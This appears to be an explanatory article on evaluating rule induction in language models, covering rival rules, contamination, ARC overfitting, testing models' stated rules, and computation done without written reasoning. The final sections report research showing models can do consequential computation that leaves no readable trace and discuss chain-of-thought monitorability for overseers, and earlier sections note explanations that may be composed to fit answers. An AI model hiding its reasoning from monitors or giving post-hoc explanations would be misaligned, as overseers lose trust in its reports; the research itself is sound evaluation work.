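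With 1,000 such rivals, the chance that at least one survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, 1,000 × 0.8ᵐ. This limit, the union bound, holds even if the rivals closely resemble one another. It falls below 5% at 45 items. For K rivals, the number of items has to exceed

ln(K / 0.05) / ln(1 / a).

| Share of inputs on which each rival agrees | Items for one rival | Items for 1,000 rivals |
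|---|---|---|
| One third | 3 | 10 |
| 80% | 14 | 45 |
| 90% | 29 | 94 |
| 99% | 299 | 986 |

"Take the second item" belongs in the top row because the largest of three different digits is in second place a third of the time, so a random test exposes it quickly. The number of items required grows slowly with the number of rival rules, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rivals. At 80% agreement, going from a thousand rivals to a million raises the requirement only from 45 items to 76. Rules that differ from the correct one only in rare cases take many more test items to rule out, as the bottom row shows.

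The formula doesn't help an evaluator who rules out no rules in advance. For 3⁷¹⁸ rival rules at 80% agreement, it requires more than 3,500 items, but only 720 lists exist. The evaluator has to exclude some rules on other grounds, such as how simple the rules are or what solvers are known to get wrong.

If the evaluator can name a rival rule, one well-chosen item can replace many random ones. The "starts with 6" rule agrees with the intended rule on 90% of lists, so it would take 29 random items to bring the chance that the two agree on every item below 5%. The list [6, 1, 2] separates them in one item, because one rule gives 1 and the other gives 6. Even if a solver following the rival rule accidentally gives the intended answer 5% of the time, one separating item has only a 5% chance of failing to detect the rival, and two have a 0.25% chance if the slips are independent.

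A computer can choose most of the test lists. The evaluator writes the intended rule and its rivals as short programs, runs them on thousands of random lists, and keeps the lists on which many rivals give a different answer from the intended rule. It also makes sense to include some unfiltered random lists, because only they have a fair chance of exposing a rival rule that nobody thought of.

Wrong answers are a good source of realistic rival rules. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who solved about 80% to 90% of them. Those who got a puzzle wrong often produced the same wrong grid. The researchers counted a first-attempt error as common only if at least five people had submitted the same grid. Identical errors are unlikely to be random slips, so many probably reflect a shared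 rival rule, though some could come from leaving out the same last step. An evaluator can work out which rule would produce a common error, then look for inputs for which that rule and the intended one give different outputs. Asking models to state their rules, as researchers have done with ConceptARC, can reveal more rival rules.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) examined wrong answers to letter-string analogies. Alternative rules that fitted the example, such as always replacing the last letter with the same one, accounted for 39% of the human errors they sampled, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Graders mark these answers wrong even though the solver found a rule that fits. A rival rule can therefore make a score too low if the test items distinguish it from the intended rule, or too high if they don't.

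### New symbols and new alphabets

A model that has read many alphabetical sequences may continue "ijkl" correctly without having a general idea of "the next item in an order". An evaluator can test for this by keeping the rule and changing the symbols.

In response to a 2023 report that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy, Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the alphabet with a sequence of non-letter symbols, and showed the new order with each problem. One such alphabet from the debate ends in "u o p d i c s e". In that alphabet, replacing the last letter of "pdic" with its successor gives "pdis", while a solver that reverted to the ordinary alphabet would answer "pdid".

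On the simplest problems, people did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse, especially with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right and GPT-4 got 45%. The gap narrowed on harder problems, where people also did badly. Lewis and Mitchell cut off the models' replies after the answer, so the letter-string results are for answers given without written reasoning.

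A fall in accuracy could mean that the model didn't understand the new alphabet. The researchers checked this by asking for the letter after or before a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time, even for letters that had moved. It could find the next letter when asked directly but often failed to use that ability in an analogy.

They also tested digit matrices, three-by-three arrangements of numbers with one entry missing. Replacing the digits with symbols lowered GPT-4's score only from 81% to 79%. Moving the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner to a random position lowered the score to 48%, although GPT-4 located the gap correctly in all nine trials of a separate check. People scored 72% with the gap in its usual place and 77% with it moved. An evaluator who had changed only the symbols would have concluded that GPT-4's method was robust. Evaluators therefore have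 reason to change several features, one at a time, including layout and order.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who wrote the 2023 report, disputed what the altered alphabets measure. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they argued that solving these problems means converting letters into positions, which requires counting, a known weakness of language models. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people. Of its remaining errors, 46% followed a valid alternative rule. Lewis and Mitchell reply that a person can tell which letter comes after c without knowing that p is the 21st letter.

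The experiment partly supports Webb and colleagues, since the model could work out what to do with the positions once it had them. But the experiment changed more than the model's ability to count. The version without code had to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote a long chain of thought, which may have contributed to the improvement. The results show that GPT-4 could solve the problems with help, but not how it solved the ordinary ones without it.

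Newer models can do much better. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got 99% right when the relevant letters were next to each other and 97% when they were two places apart. GLM-5.3 got 59% and 30%. A group of people tested earlier scored 51.5% on the wider spacing.

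GPT-5.4's result is strong evidence that its success on letter strings doesn't depend on the normal alphabet. The low scores are harder to interpret because Long and colleagues didn't run the same problems in the normal alphabet. GLM-5.3, for example, may have struggled with the transformations rather than with the scrambled alphabet. All the problems used the same scrambled alphabet, which has been public since 2023 and may be in the training data. Shuffling the letters again for each problem would avoid this, and the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders are more than enough to give every problem its own.

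### Signs of a remembered answer

Contamination means that a model's training data included test material. A model that has memorized the answer doesn't need the demonstrations. If it has memorized only the rule, it still has to match the rule to the demonstrations and apply it to a new input.

Removing the demonstrations, as when measuring the guess rate, can also reveal remembered answers. If the correct output is a large grid that can't be inferred from the input alone, a model that produces it without demonstrations has almost certainly seen it before. The list puzzle has so few possible answers that a model could guess the right one, so the evaluator can instead change the demonstrations and keep the test item. If [2, 9, 4] now gives 2 and [1, 7, 3] gives 1, the answer for [5, 8, 6] should be 5, and a model that still outputs 8 is ignoring the demonstrations.

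For ARC puzzles, the evaluator can permute the colour codes, for instance by swapping 3s and 7s in all the grids, including the correct output. Few ARC rules depend on particular colours, so most puzzles stay equally hard for a solver that works from the demonstrations. If black stays as the background, the other nine colours can be arranged in 362,880 ways. A fall in accuracy after recolouring suggests that the model relied on the original version. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that it did not, because a developer may have trained the model on recoloured copies.

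New puzzles rule out remembered answers more thoroughly. For *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used programs to generate new examples of arithmetic, cipher and list rules. The model had to write its rule as a Python function, and a task counted as solved only if the function got all ten test examples right. When it gave its rule directly, GPT-4o solved 68% of the Caesar cipher tasks, which shift each letter by a fixed number of places, and 48% of the Atbash tasks, which reverse the alphabet. It solved only 5% of the tasks in which the cipher replaced letters according to the order of keys on a keyboard.

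Li and colleagues consider the tasks comparable in complexity and suggest that correct answers may come from recited patterns. The example words were new, so GPT-4o couldn't have remembered their encryptions as a set, but its training data surely included the Caesar cipher many times. Familiarity is a plausible reason for the gap but may not be the only one, because a single number describes a Caesar shift, while the keyboard cipher requires the order of 26 keys. DeepSeek-V3 also did slightly better on the keyboard cipher (25%) than on Atbash (22%), which familiarity alone doesn't easily explain. To test whether a model can infer an unfamiliar rule, an evaluator needs new rules as well as new examples.

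Another check is whether accuracy falls as problems get harder. A model that works out its answers should fail more often on hard problems, but one that remembers them need not. Greenblatt (December 2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tried this on well-known competition mathematics problem sets. Claude Opus 4.5, answering at once without written reasoning, got 80% to 90% right regardless of difficulty. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of contamination and assembled a set of less familiar problems, on which accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

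The check needs puzzles that range widely in difficulty and a sensible way to measure that difficulty. If every puzzle is easy for the model, its accuracy will be high and flat without any help from memory. Greenblatt used difficulty ratings from Opus 4.5 itself, which is convenient but ties the measure to the model under test. For rule-induction puzzles, the share of people who solve each one would be a more independent measure. Flat accuracy doesn't show which answers the model remembered, and the model may have remembered a few famous puzzles even if its accuracy falls as difficulty rises.

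### Overfitting to ARC

ARC Prize tries to prevent memorisation by not publishing its official test tasks. Chollet and colleagues still see some risk of leaks from the hidden set used for interim leaderboard scores, because those tasks have been sent to models through commercial services.

Hidden tasks protect against remembered answers, but they offer less protection against overfitting. In traditional overfitting, a model learns the details of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Chollet and colleagues describe a newer form in which the model does well on the hidden test too. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, a reasoning model trained on plenty of public material can adapt what it knows to them. Its score then overstates how well it would handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

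They say this is now happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names unprompted, but they don't compare the model's score with its score on equally hard, less familiar tasks. They also say reasoning models have made real progress in adapting to tasks somewhat different from what the models know. Overfitting is plausible for the leading models, but its effect on their scores remains unknown.

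The foundation responded by changing the format in ARC-AGI-3. An evaluator who keeps using static puzzles could write two new sets that people find equally hard, one with the kinds of rules common in public ARC tasks and one with unfamiliar kinds. If a model did much worse on the unfamiliar set, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much familiarity had helped it.

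## Asking the model for its rule and testing what it says

Asking a model for its rule can reveal rival rules that nobody had thought to test. The stated rule may be wrong, but a general rule predicts an answer for every possible list, so the evaluator can test it on a few new lists.

First, the evaluator shows the model the demonstrations and asks for both an answer and a rule. A person or another model then turns the rule into a short program. The translator should not see the demonstrations, because someone who knows the right outputs may repair a vague or faulty rule without noticing. For the list puzzle, "pick the biggest one" becomes one line of code. The evaluator runs the program on the demonstrations and on some new items, and gives the same new items to the model.

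Testing the model's stated rule produces three scores. Fit is the share of demonstrations that the stated rule reproduces. Consistency is the share of the model's answers that the stated rule predicts, whether or not those answers are correct. Match is whether the stated rule gives the same output as the intended rule for every allowed input, even if the wording differs.

The table applies the scores to five imaginary models, which all answer 8 to [5, 8, 6]. The other three lists are [8, 1, 5], [3, 2, 5] and [7, 2, 9], so the correct answers for all four lists are 8, 8, 5 and 9.

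| Model | Stated rule | Answers | Correct | Fit | Consistency | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Take the largest number | 8, 8, 5, 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| B | Take the second number | 8, 1, 2, 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | No |
| C | Take the second number | 8, 8, 5, 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | No |
| D | Take the largest number | 8, 1, 2, 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | Yes |
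| E | Take the last number | 8, 8, 5, 9 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | No |

Model B's answers follow the wrong rule, but its explanation describes them accurately. Model C answers correctly but gives a poor explanation. Model D can state the intended rule, but its answers don't follow it. A grader who read only the explanations would prefer D to C.

Model E's rule predicts two of the model's four answers by accident, because two of the lists end in their largest number. Consistency therefore has a guess rate, just as accuracy does. The guess rate is higher when the answers are only "true" or "false". If a rule and a model each label 30% of objects true, independently of each other, they still agree on 58% of them.

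### GPT-4's rules for made-up words

Loo and colleagues calculated all three scores for GPT-4 on the "wudsy" task. They ran the tests in April 2024, so the results describe an old model. The task has 112 hidden rules. Thirty-four are propositional, meaning "and", "or" and "not" are enough to express them, as in "circle or blue". The other 78 are first-order rules, which also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

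For each rule, GPT-4 labelled 25 sets containing about 75 objects altogether, and saw the correct labels for all earlier sets before it labelled the next one. The researchers ran this task once with labels alone and once with an instruction to state the rule before labelling each set. GPT-3.5 drafted translations of the stated rules into Python, and the researchers checked and corrected the translations for every propositional rule and for a random sample of 16 first-order rules.

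| GPT-4's results | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the last quarter of objects, labels alone | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Accuracy on the last quarter of objects, with a stated rule | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Average fit | 90.1% | 76.6% (sample) |
| Consistency | 96.3% | 95.5% (sample) |
| Final stated rules that match | 44.1% | 0% |

By the end, GPT-4 labelled propositional objects about as accurately as people, who averaged 93.2%, but it had stated the right rule for only 15 of the 34 concepts. Loo and colleagues counted a final rule as right if it reproduced every label. For propositional rules, this criterion comes close to true equivalence, because there are only 27 kinds of object and 75 random draws would include about 25 of them.

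Some of GPT-4's matching rules were wordy. For "circle or blue", it gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which is equivalent. But for "circle and blue", it gave "large and blue", which fits 85% of the labels. It did badly on all three rules of the form "one or the other but not both", where its best final rule fitted 74% of the labels.

None of GPT-4's final first-order rules mentioned the other objects in the set. The rules combined features of individual objects instead, which sometimes worked well. For "the unique object that is a blue circle", GPT-4 gave the rule "small blue circle", which fits 98% of the labels. For "one of the smallest", it gave a long list of sizes and shapes that fits only 35%.

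The rules GPT-4 stated were wrong, but they predicted 95.5% of its labels in the sample, while the intended first-order rules predicted only 68.7% of its late labels. Although the two figures cover different sets of objects, a gap this wide is hard to explain if the stated rules only sounded plausible and were unrelated to how GPT-4 labeled objects.

A match somewhat below 100% between a model's labels and its stated rule is only weak evidence against that rule. Loo and colleagues ran the same analysis on a Bayesian program that explicitly searches for logical rules. The program found a matching rule for 28 of the 34 concepts, but its best rule predicted only 90.2% of its labels on the propositional concepts because its designers had built in some random responding to imitate people.

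Loo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's rules and labels probably come from a common representation. That is reasonable for the version of the task in which GPT-4 stated a rule, but it may not hold for the version in which it gave only labels. GPT-4 got 98.7% of the late labels right in the labels-only version, so it can hardly have been following the final rules it stated in the other version, more than half of which were wrong.

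People may not do much better at this. In the original human experiment, participants' descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying, and the experimenters didn't analyse the descriptions. The GPT-4 test also can't be repeated exactly. Loo and colleagues tried the same model name again in March 2025 and could not reproduce its earlier performance, probably because OpenAI had changed the model.

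### Right grids from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (last revised in 2026) has the largest set of hand-checked rules. The researchers gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three reasoning models from 2025 that newer models now outperform. The tasks cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. Each model had to return an output grid and a rule in plain language. The researchers compared these with grids and rules that people had given in an earlier study.

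They sorted the rules into three categories. A "correct-intended" rule captures the designer's intended idea, so it is a match. A "correct-unintended" rule works on all the demonstrations but relies on something else, so it has full fit but no match. An "incorrect" rule fails on at least one demonstration.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits the demonstrations only because of how the designers happened to draw them, and it produced a wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the least frequent values and took the second smallest, which gave the right colour. In a puzzle with a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom one as the colour that filled the smallest share of its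 bounding box. That rule would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so scoring all three would not have revealed it.

The next table shows the rules behind the correct answers when the models received the grids as digits, with medium reasoning effort and access to Python.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
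| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of each solver's correct grids. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. A benchmark that scored only the grids would have ranked o3 slightly above people and would not have shown this difference.

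The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the share of unintended and incorrect rules to 9%. If all the missing or unclear rules had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That extreme is unlikely, so o3 probably relied on such rules more often than people did, but we can't tell from the data how much more often.

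The earlier study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers, which prevents a comparison across all the tasks. o3 stated the intended rule about 57% of the time, counting both right and wrong grids. People are known to have found the intended rule in about 54% of all attempts, but the true figure must be higher, since some people surely found the rule and then made a mistake drawing the grid.

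Classifying rules takes judgment, so the researchers measured how often they agreed. Four of them independently classified 192 rules, and each pair agreed on 84.8% of them on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. This level of agreement is enough to support a difference of 20 percentage points between o3 and people, but perhaps not a difference of five points between two models. For the main results, a second person reviewed every classification and the team discussed the doubtful ones.

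The team also ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids. The overall rates barely changed, but individual rules varied between runs. o3 was either right all three times or wrong all three times on 81% of the grids, but its rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54%. A stated rule is therefore evidence about a single run, so an evaluator who wants to know how a model usually solves a puzzle has to ask it several times.

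People saw the puzzles as coloured pictures, whereas the models saw digits. This matters because many of the unintended rules use the digits, for example by treating colour 8 as larger than colour 3. People might have found the same shortcuts if they had seen digits too. The researchers reply that nobody has tested this, and that they were disputing other people's claim that high scores on the digit version prove humanlike abstraction. This is a good defence of their case against that claim, but not of the direct comparison between people and models, where any difference could come from the format rather than the solver.

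A small follow-up suggests that the digits help models. The researchers replaced each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "@" and tested GPT-5.2 on the public ARC tasks. Over two runs, its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%, and its accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The loss of number-based shortcuts could explain the drop, but so could unfamiliarity with grids made of symbols.

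With pictures, by contrast, the models found the intended rule considerably more often than their scores suggested. o3 stated it on 40.0% of the tasks but produced the correct grid on only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object. The researchers found such visual errors in about half of o3's classifiable answers and three quarters of Gemini's.

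### Finding a rule and carrying it out

A wrong answer can come from a wrong rule or from a slip in applying the right one, and early work found that slips were common. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose rules, ran them with a separate program and sent the failures back to GPT-4 for revision. On a small invented language, the program solved more than 80% of the tasks using GPT-4's rules, but GPT-4 solved almost none when it applied the same rules itself.

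The same work gives a reason to distrust direct answers. On list functions, GPT-4 got 65% of items right when it answered without stating a rule, but it got every item right on only 40% of the functions. A solver that answered by finding and applying the rule would tend to get all of a function's items right or none of them. When GPT-4 stated rules, with up to three rounds of revision and five candidate rules per round, those rules got every item right on 61% of the functions.

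In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of error in newer models by changing the rules of arithmetic. In one version, every result is 5 too large, so 123 + 10 gives 138. In another, the solver reverses the digits of each number before adding and then reverses the result, so 123 + 10 gives 223. The models saw up to 512 solved sums, reasoned step by step, and answered a new one.

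When an answer was wrong by the intended rule, the researchers gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the model's explanation, without the question or the examples, and asked it to write a Python function. They accepted the answer as valid if the function reproduced both the answer and all the examples. This raised GPT-5's accuracy by 59 percentage points when it had seen a single example, but made almost no difference with 16 or more. Most of GPT-5's apparent errors after one example were reasonable answers to an ambiguous puzzle.

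This kind of check depends on the translator. The researchers read 100 of the translations and judged 96 faithful, but when an explanation contained no clear rule, they accepted any translation that reproduced the model's answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also report separate scores for inferring and executing a rule, using only the answers that were wrong by the intended rule. With eight examples, GPT-5 scored 19.7% for inference and 98.3% for execution. The inference score probably measures whether the model's rule fits the examples. They describe it as agreement with the true rule, but a model that stated the true rule and applied it correctly would not have given a wrong answer. Either way, GPT-5's errors came mainly from correctly following a wrong rule. Qwen2.5 14B, a much smaller model, scored only 56.3% for execution.

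A simpler test is to tell the model the rule and see whether it still fails. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 24.9% of the reversed-digit sums right, and 85.3% once the prompt also stated the rule, so its problem there was finding the rule. When the results were in another number base, stating the rule raised its accuracy only from 36.0% to 43.6%, so it mostly struggled with the conversion.

Conversely, a model may act well without being able to state the rule. In June 2026, Zheng, Misra and colleagues published HERO'S JOURNEY, a text adventure in which a warrior must defeat a guardian. The guardian's class and role determine which weapon will work, or which steps the warrior must take and in what order. The model has to infer this connection from accounts of earlier quests and, in a separate prompt, describe the rule. Another language model grades the description from 0 for wrong to 2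 for correct, and the researchers rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1.

The demonstrations vary enough to distinguish the intended rule from others of its general type. If every ranger in the accounts were also a berserker, for example, a solver couldn't tell which trait mattered. The variety doesn't exclude contrived rules like Goodman's, but it makes success easier to interpret than in a puzzle with two demonstrations.

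Across six models and eight tasks, better descriptions of the rule tended to accompany better play, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Among the seven people who took part, the correlation was 0.85. In one task, the rule has an exception in which a certain role always calls for the same weapon, whatever the guardian's class. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for play on this task and 0 for describing the rule, while people scored 0.78 for play and 1.00 for description.

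To interpret Gemini's 0.60, an evaluator needs to know what random guessing would score. The score for play is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency of (n/t − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of options and t is the attempt that succeeded. With four options, the efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt, 0.33 on the second, 0.11 on the third and 0 on the fourth. A solver that tried the four weapons in random order would average 0.36, so Gemini did better than random guessing without stating any part of the rule.

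Other results look much like guessing. In one task, the guardian's class decides whether the role affects the weapon's size or its colour. There are six options, and trying them in random order would score 0.29 on average. The six models scored between 0.23 and 0.38. For their descriptions of the rule, four scored 0 and the best scored 0.20. Zheng and colleagues suspect the models were copying, because their scores rose and fell with the chance of succeeding by picking a weapon from the demonstrations.

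Four of the other tasks provide better evidence of rule induction. As GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were given more demonstrations, their scores rose until there were enough to identify the rule, then levelled off when that number was doubled. If the scores had risen mainly because the models had more material to copy from, they should have kept rising.

Even here, a description score of 0 is ambiguous, because the graders compared each description only with the intended rule and nobody tested the stated rules against the models' moves. A model could have scored 0 while accurately describing a rival rule it was following, like model B in the first table.

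### Explanations graded by an olympiad jury

Specialists can judge parts of an explanation that are hard to turn into code. In the International Linguistics Olympiad, school students receive a few sentences or words in an unfamiliar language, work out its rules, and earn separate points for their answers and their explanations. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems the five individual problems from the 2026 contest before the problems were public. Members of the official jury then graded five of the systems using nearly the same procedure as for the students.

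Claude Opus 4.8 received 79.5 points from the jury, which would have placed it fourth, above the lowest-scoring student gold medalist at 70.0. An automatic comparison of final answers alone had given the model 75.1. The winning entry among the small models, which had to run on a single modest graphics card within 30 minutes, scored 19.8 on the automatic comparison and 5.9 with the jury. Part of that drop is due to missing credit for explanations. The automatic method also awards points for sharing characters with the right answer, which the jury doesn't.

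The jurors noticed that the systems tended to explain one question at a time. In a problem about colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini 3.6 Flash first proposed that the words for certain objects come from doubling colour words. On a later question about how the colour words are formed, it switched to the correct account, in which some colour words come from doubling and others from comparison. The setup encouraged this, because the researchers asked for a separate explanation for every question.

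Some explanations were also more complicated than the students'. Gemini divided a Komnzo verb in the wrong place and then added a sound change to make the pieces fit. An exception added for a single example is a warning sign in any stated rule, because it makes the rule fit that example without making it more likely to hold for the next one.

Testers using a rule-induction test should run each stated rule on the other items in the same puzzle, because a model that invents a new rule for every list can be perfectly consistent on each list taken alone. If it explains one answer with "take the second number" and another with "take the largest number", running both rules on both lists will reveal the conflict, provided the rules give different answers on at least one list.

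### A rule composed to fit the answer

Suppose a model answers 8 to [5, 8, 6] by copying the middle number, then says its rule is "take the largest number" when the evaluator asks. All three scores are perfect because the stated rule fits both demonstrations, matches the intended rule, and predicts the one answer the model has given. Any rule a model makes up to fit its earlier answers will predict those answers.

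Asking for the rule first creates a different problem, because the model then reads the rule as it answers. High consistency may only mean that the model can follow a rule it has just written. This is useful to know if people will always use the model that way, but it is weak evidence about answers given without a stated rule. In the GPT-4 experiment, asking for the rule first changed how the model worked, lowering late accuracy by about five percentage points on both kinds of concept.

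The ConceptARC results have a similar limit. The grid agreed with the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers could judge, and in 98% of o3's text answers. This is much better evidence than agreement on a single number, because a whole grid is harder to predict. But the models wrote the rule and the grid in the same reply, after reasoning about both, and the researchers tested each rule on only one new grid.

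A better test uses separate conversations. In one, the evaluator asks for the rule. In each of the others, the evaluator gives the model the demonstrations and one new list, and the model gives only its answer. The model cannot copy the stated rule or its earlier answers, so agreement has to come from something the conversations share, such as the demonstrations or how the model tends to interpret them.

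The choice of lists also matters. If the stated rule is the intended one, consistency equals accuracy and adds no information. Consistency is most informative when the stated rule is wrong. A model that says "take the second number" and, in another conversation, answers 1 to [8, 1, 5] has made the mistake its rule predicts. A few such mistakes are better evidence that the model follows its stated rule than a long run of correct answers, which many other rules would also predict.

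As a control, the evaluator can show the same demonstrations to a different model and ask it for a rule. If that rule predicts the first model's answers as well as the first model's own stated rule does, the first model's explanation need not draw on any knowledge of how it reached those answers. The model may have solved the puzzle again, by different means, to explain them. The control can't show whether it did, because that depends on whether models can report on reasoning they don't write out, and on whether the stated rule corresponds to anything inside the network.

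## What models can work out without written steps, and whether they can describe it

A model can describe unwritten reasoning only if it did some. If a model answers "8" at once because it found the rule "take the largest number", the network must have compared the demonstrations, identified the rule and applied it before producing its first token. That is easy to believe for the list puzzle, but the rule in a harder puzzle might take more steps to find than the network can perform before it answers. Luck, memory or a simpler rule that gives the same answer would then be a better explanation.

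### Forcing an immediate answer

To measure what a model can work out without written steps, an evaluator has to keep it from writing anything useful before its answer. An instruction alone is unreliable, because a model that usually explains itself may do so anyway. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt told the models to reply with just a number and first showed them ten other problems, each followed only by its answer. For Anthropic's models, he also started the reply with "Answer:", so that whatever the model wrote next was part of the answer. This wasn't possible with the other models, so he put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead.

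The evaluator then has to check that the model answered without written steps, by reading the replies for words before the number and, with a reasoning model, confirming that the provider reports no reasoning tokens. A long answer can also let the model work in steps as it writes, since even a number like 2,034 may take more than one token. In a rule-induction test, the ten practice problems need different rules from the test problem, or they would serve as extra demonstrations.

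### How much fits into a silent answer

Greenblatt assembled his main set of 907 competition problems to avoid memorised answers. Most are easy problems from American middle-school contests. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when answering immediately, without written reasoning, and 90.6% when it had 12,000 reasoning tokens available.

One problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 105 (7 × 5 × 3 × 1) when the prompt contained five copies of the problem. Under the same conditions, it failed to count the eight three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. Both problems come from a group that should each take a strong student three to four minutes, and the model solved about half of them.

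A second set leaves less room for memory, because a program generated its 3,000 arithmetic expressions. A typical one is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means "divide and round down". The answer is 2,034. The obvious way to get there is to multiply −35 by 23, divide by 30 and round down, multiply by −68, subtract the result from −65, and subtract that from 133. Each of these five steps needs the result of the one before. Opus 4.5 got 46% of such expressions right without writing any of the steps. The answers don't show whether the network took this route or another, but it can hardly have looked them up.

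The model scored higher when the prompt included extra text, even text unrelated to the problem. On the competition problems, repeating the problem five times raised its score from 45% to 51%, and so did adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Rows of dots and 300 words of dummy Latin worked about as well. Since this filler contains no information about the problem, the benefit probably comes from extra computation. The network runs all its layers at every token of the prompt, and later tokens can use the results, so filler lets it do more computation in parallel. Filler doesn't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps, which still depends on the number of layers.

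The gains on the arithmetic expressions varied widely between models.

| Model | Expression once | Ten copies | Once, plus filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |

Older and weaker models gained nothing from either method. Gemini 3 Pro gained 15 points from repeats and lost 21 from filler. An evaluator who tries only one plain prompt can therefore underestimate what a model can do without written steps. Repeating the demonstrations for clarity may unintentionally give the model extra workspace.

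Both sets contain a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt says that repeats and filler may help only with arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also reports that recent leading models can, without being trained to, do consequential computation that leaves no readable trace. Those experiments also used synthetic tasks, so they show that models have this ability but don't measure how often models use it in ordinary work.

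Smaller models can struggle with as few as two unwritten steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, then asked them for a birth year that they could find only by first working out which person the question meant. Most did little better than random guessing. The largest models had an advantage, but it mostly disappeared with 500 tokens of background text. Adding recurrent branches, which reuse earlier results inside the network, didn't make the two-step answers reliable.

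Model size probably explains only part of the large gap between this result and Greenblatt's. The same few arithmetic operations appear very often in training data, whereas each fact about a person may appear rarely. The number of steps a model can carry out without writing them down seems to depend on how well it has learned each one. If so, a model is more likely to manage "take the largest number" or "sort the list" without written steps than a rule with an unfamiliar operation in the middle.

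### Why newer models can do more in silence

A percentage score depends on which problems are in the set. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, also from December 2025, Greenblatt converted the scores into a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Opus 4.5's horizon was 3.5 minutes when it answered at once, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every nine months. The solving times are Opus 4.5's estimates for a typical student who qualifies for a selective American mathematics exam. No students took part, so the true horizon could be noticeably higher or lower.

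A horizon that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of 2.5 in a year. If the trend has continued, the leading models of December 2026 can do considerably more without written steps than Opus 4.5 could.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, wanted to know how well overseers will be able to follow what models are doing. One rough indicator they use is no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without written reasoning. The more a model can do this way, the less it needs to write its reasoning down. They found that no-CoT capability improves with lower base-model perplexity and with some changes to the architecture.

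A base model is a language model before its developers train it to chat or to reason at length. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts real text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

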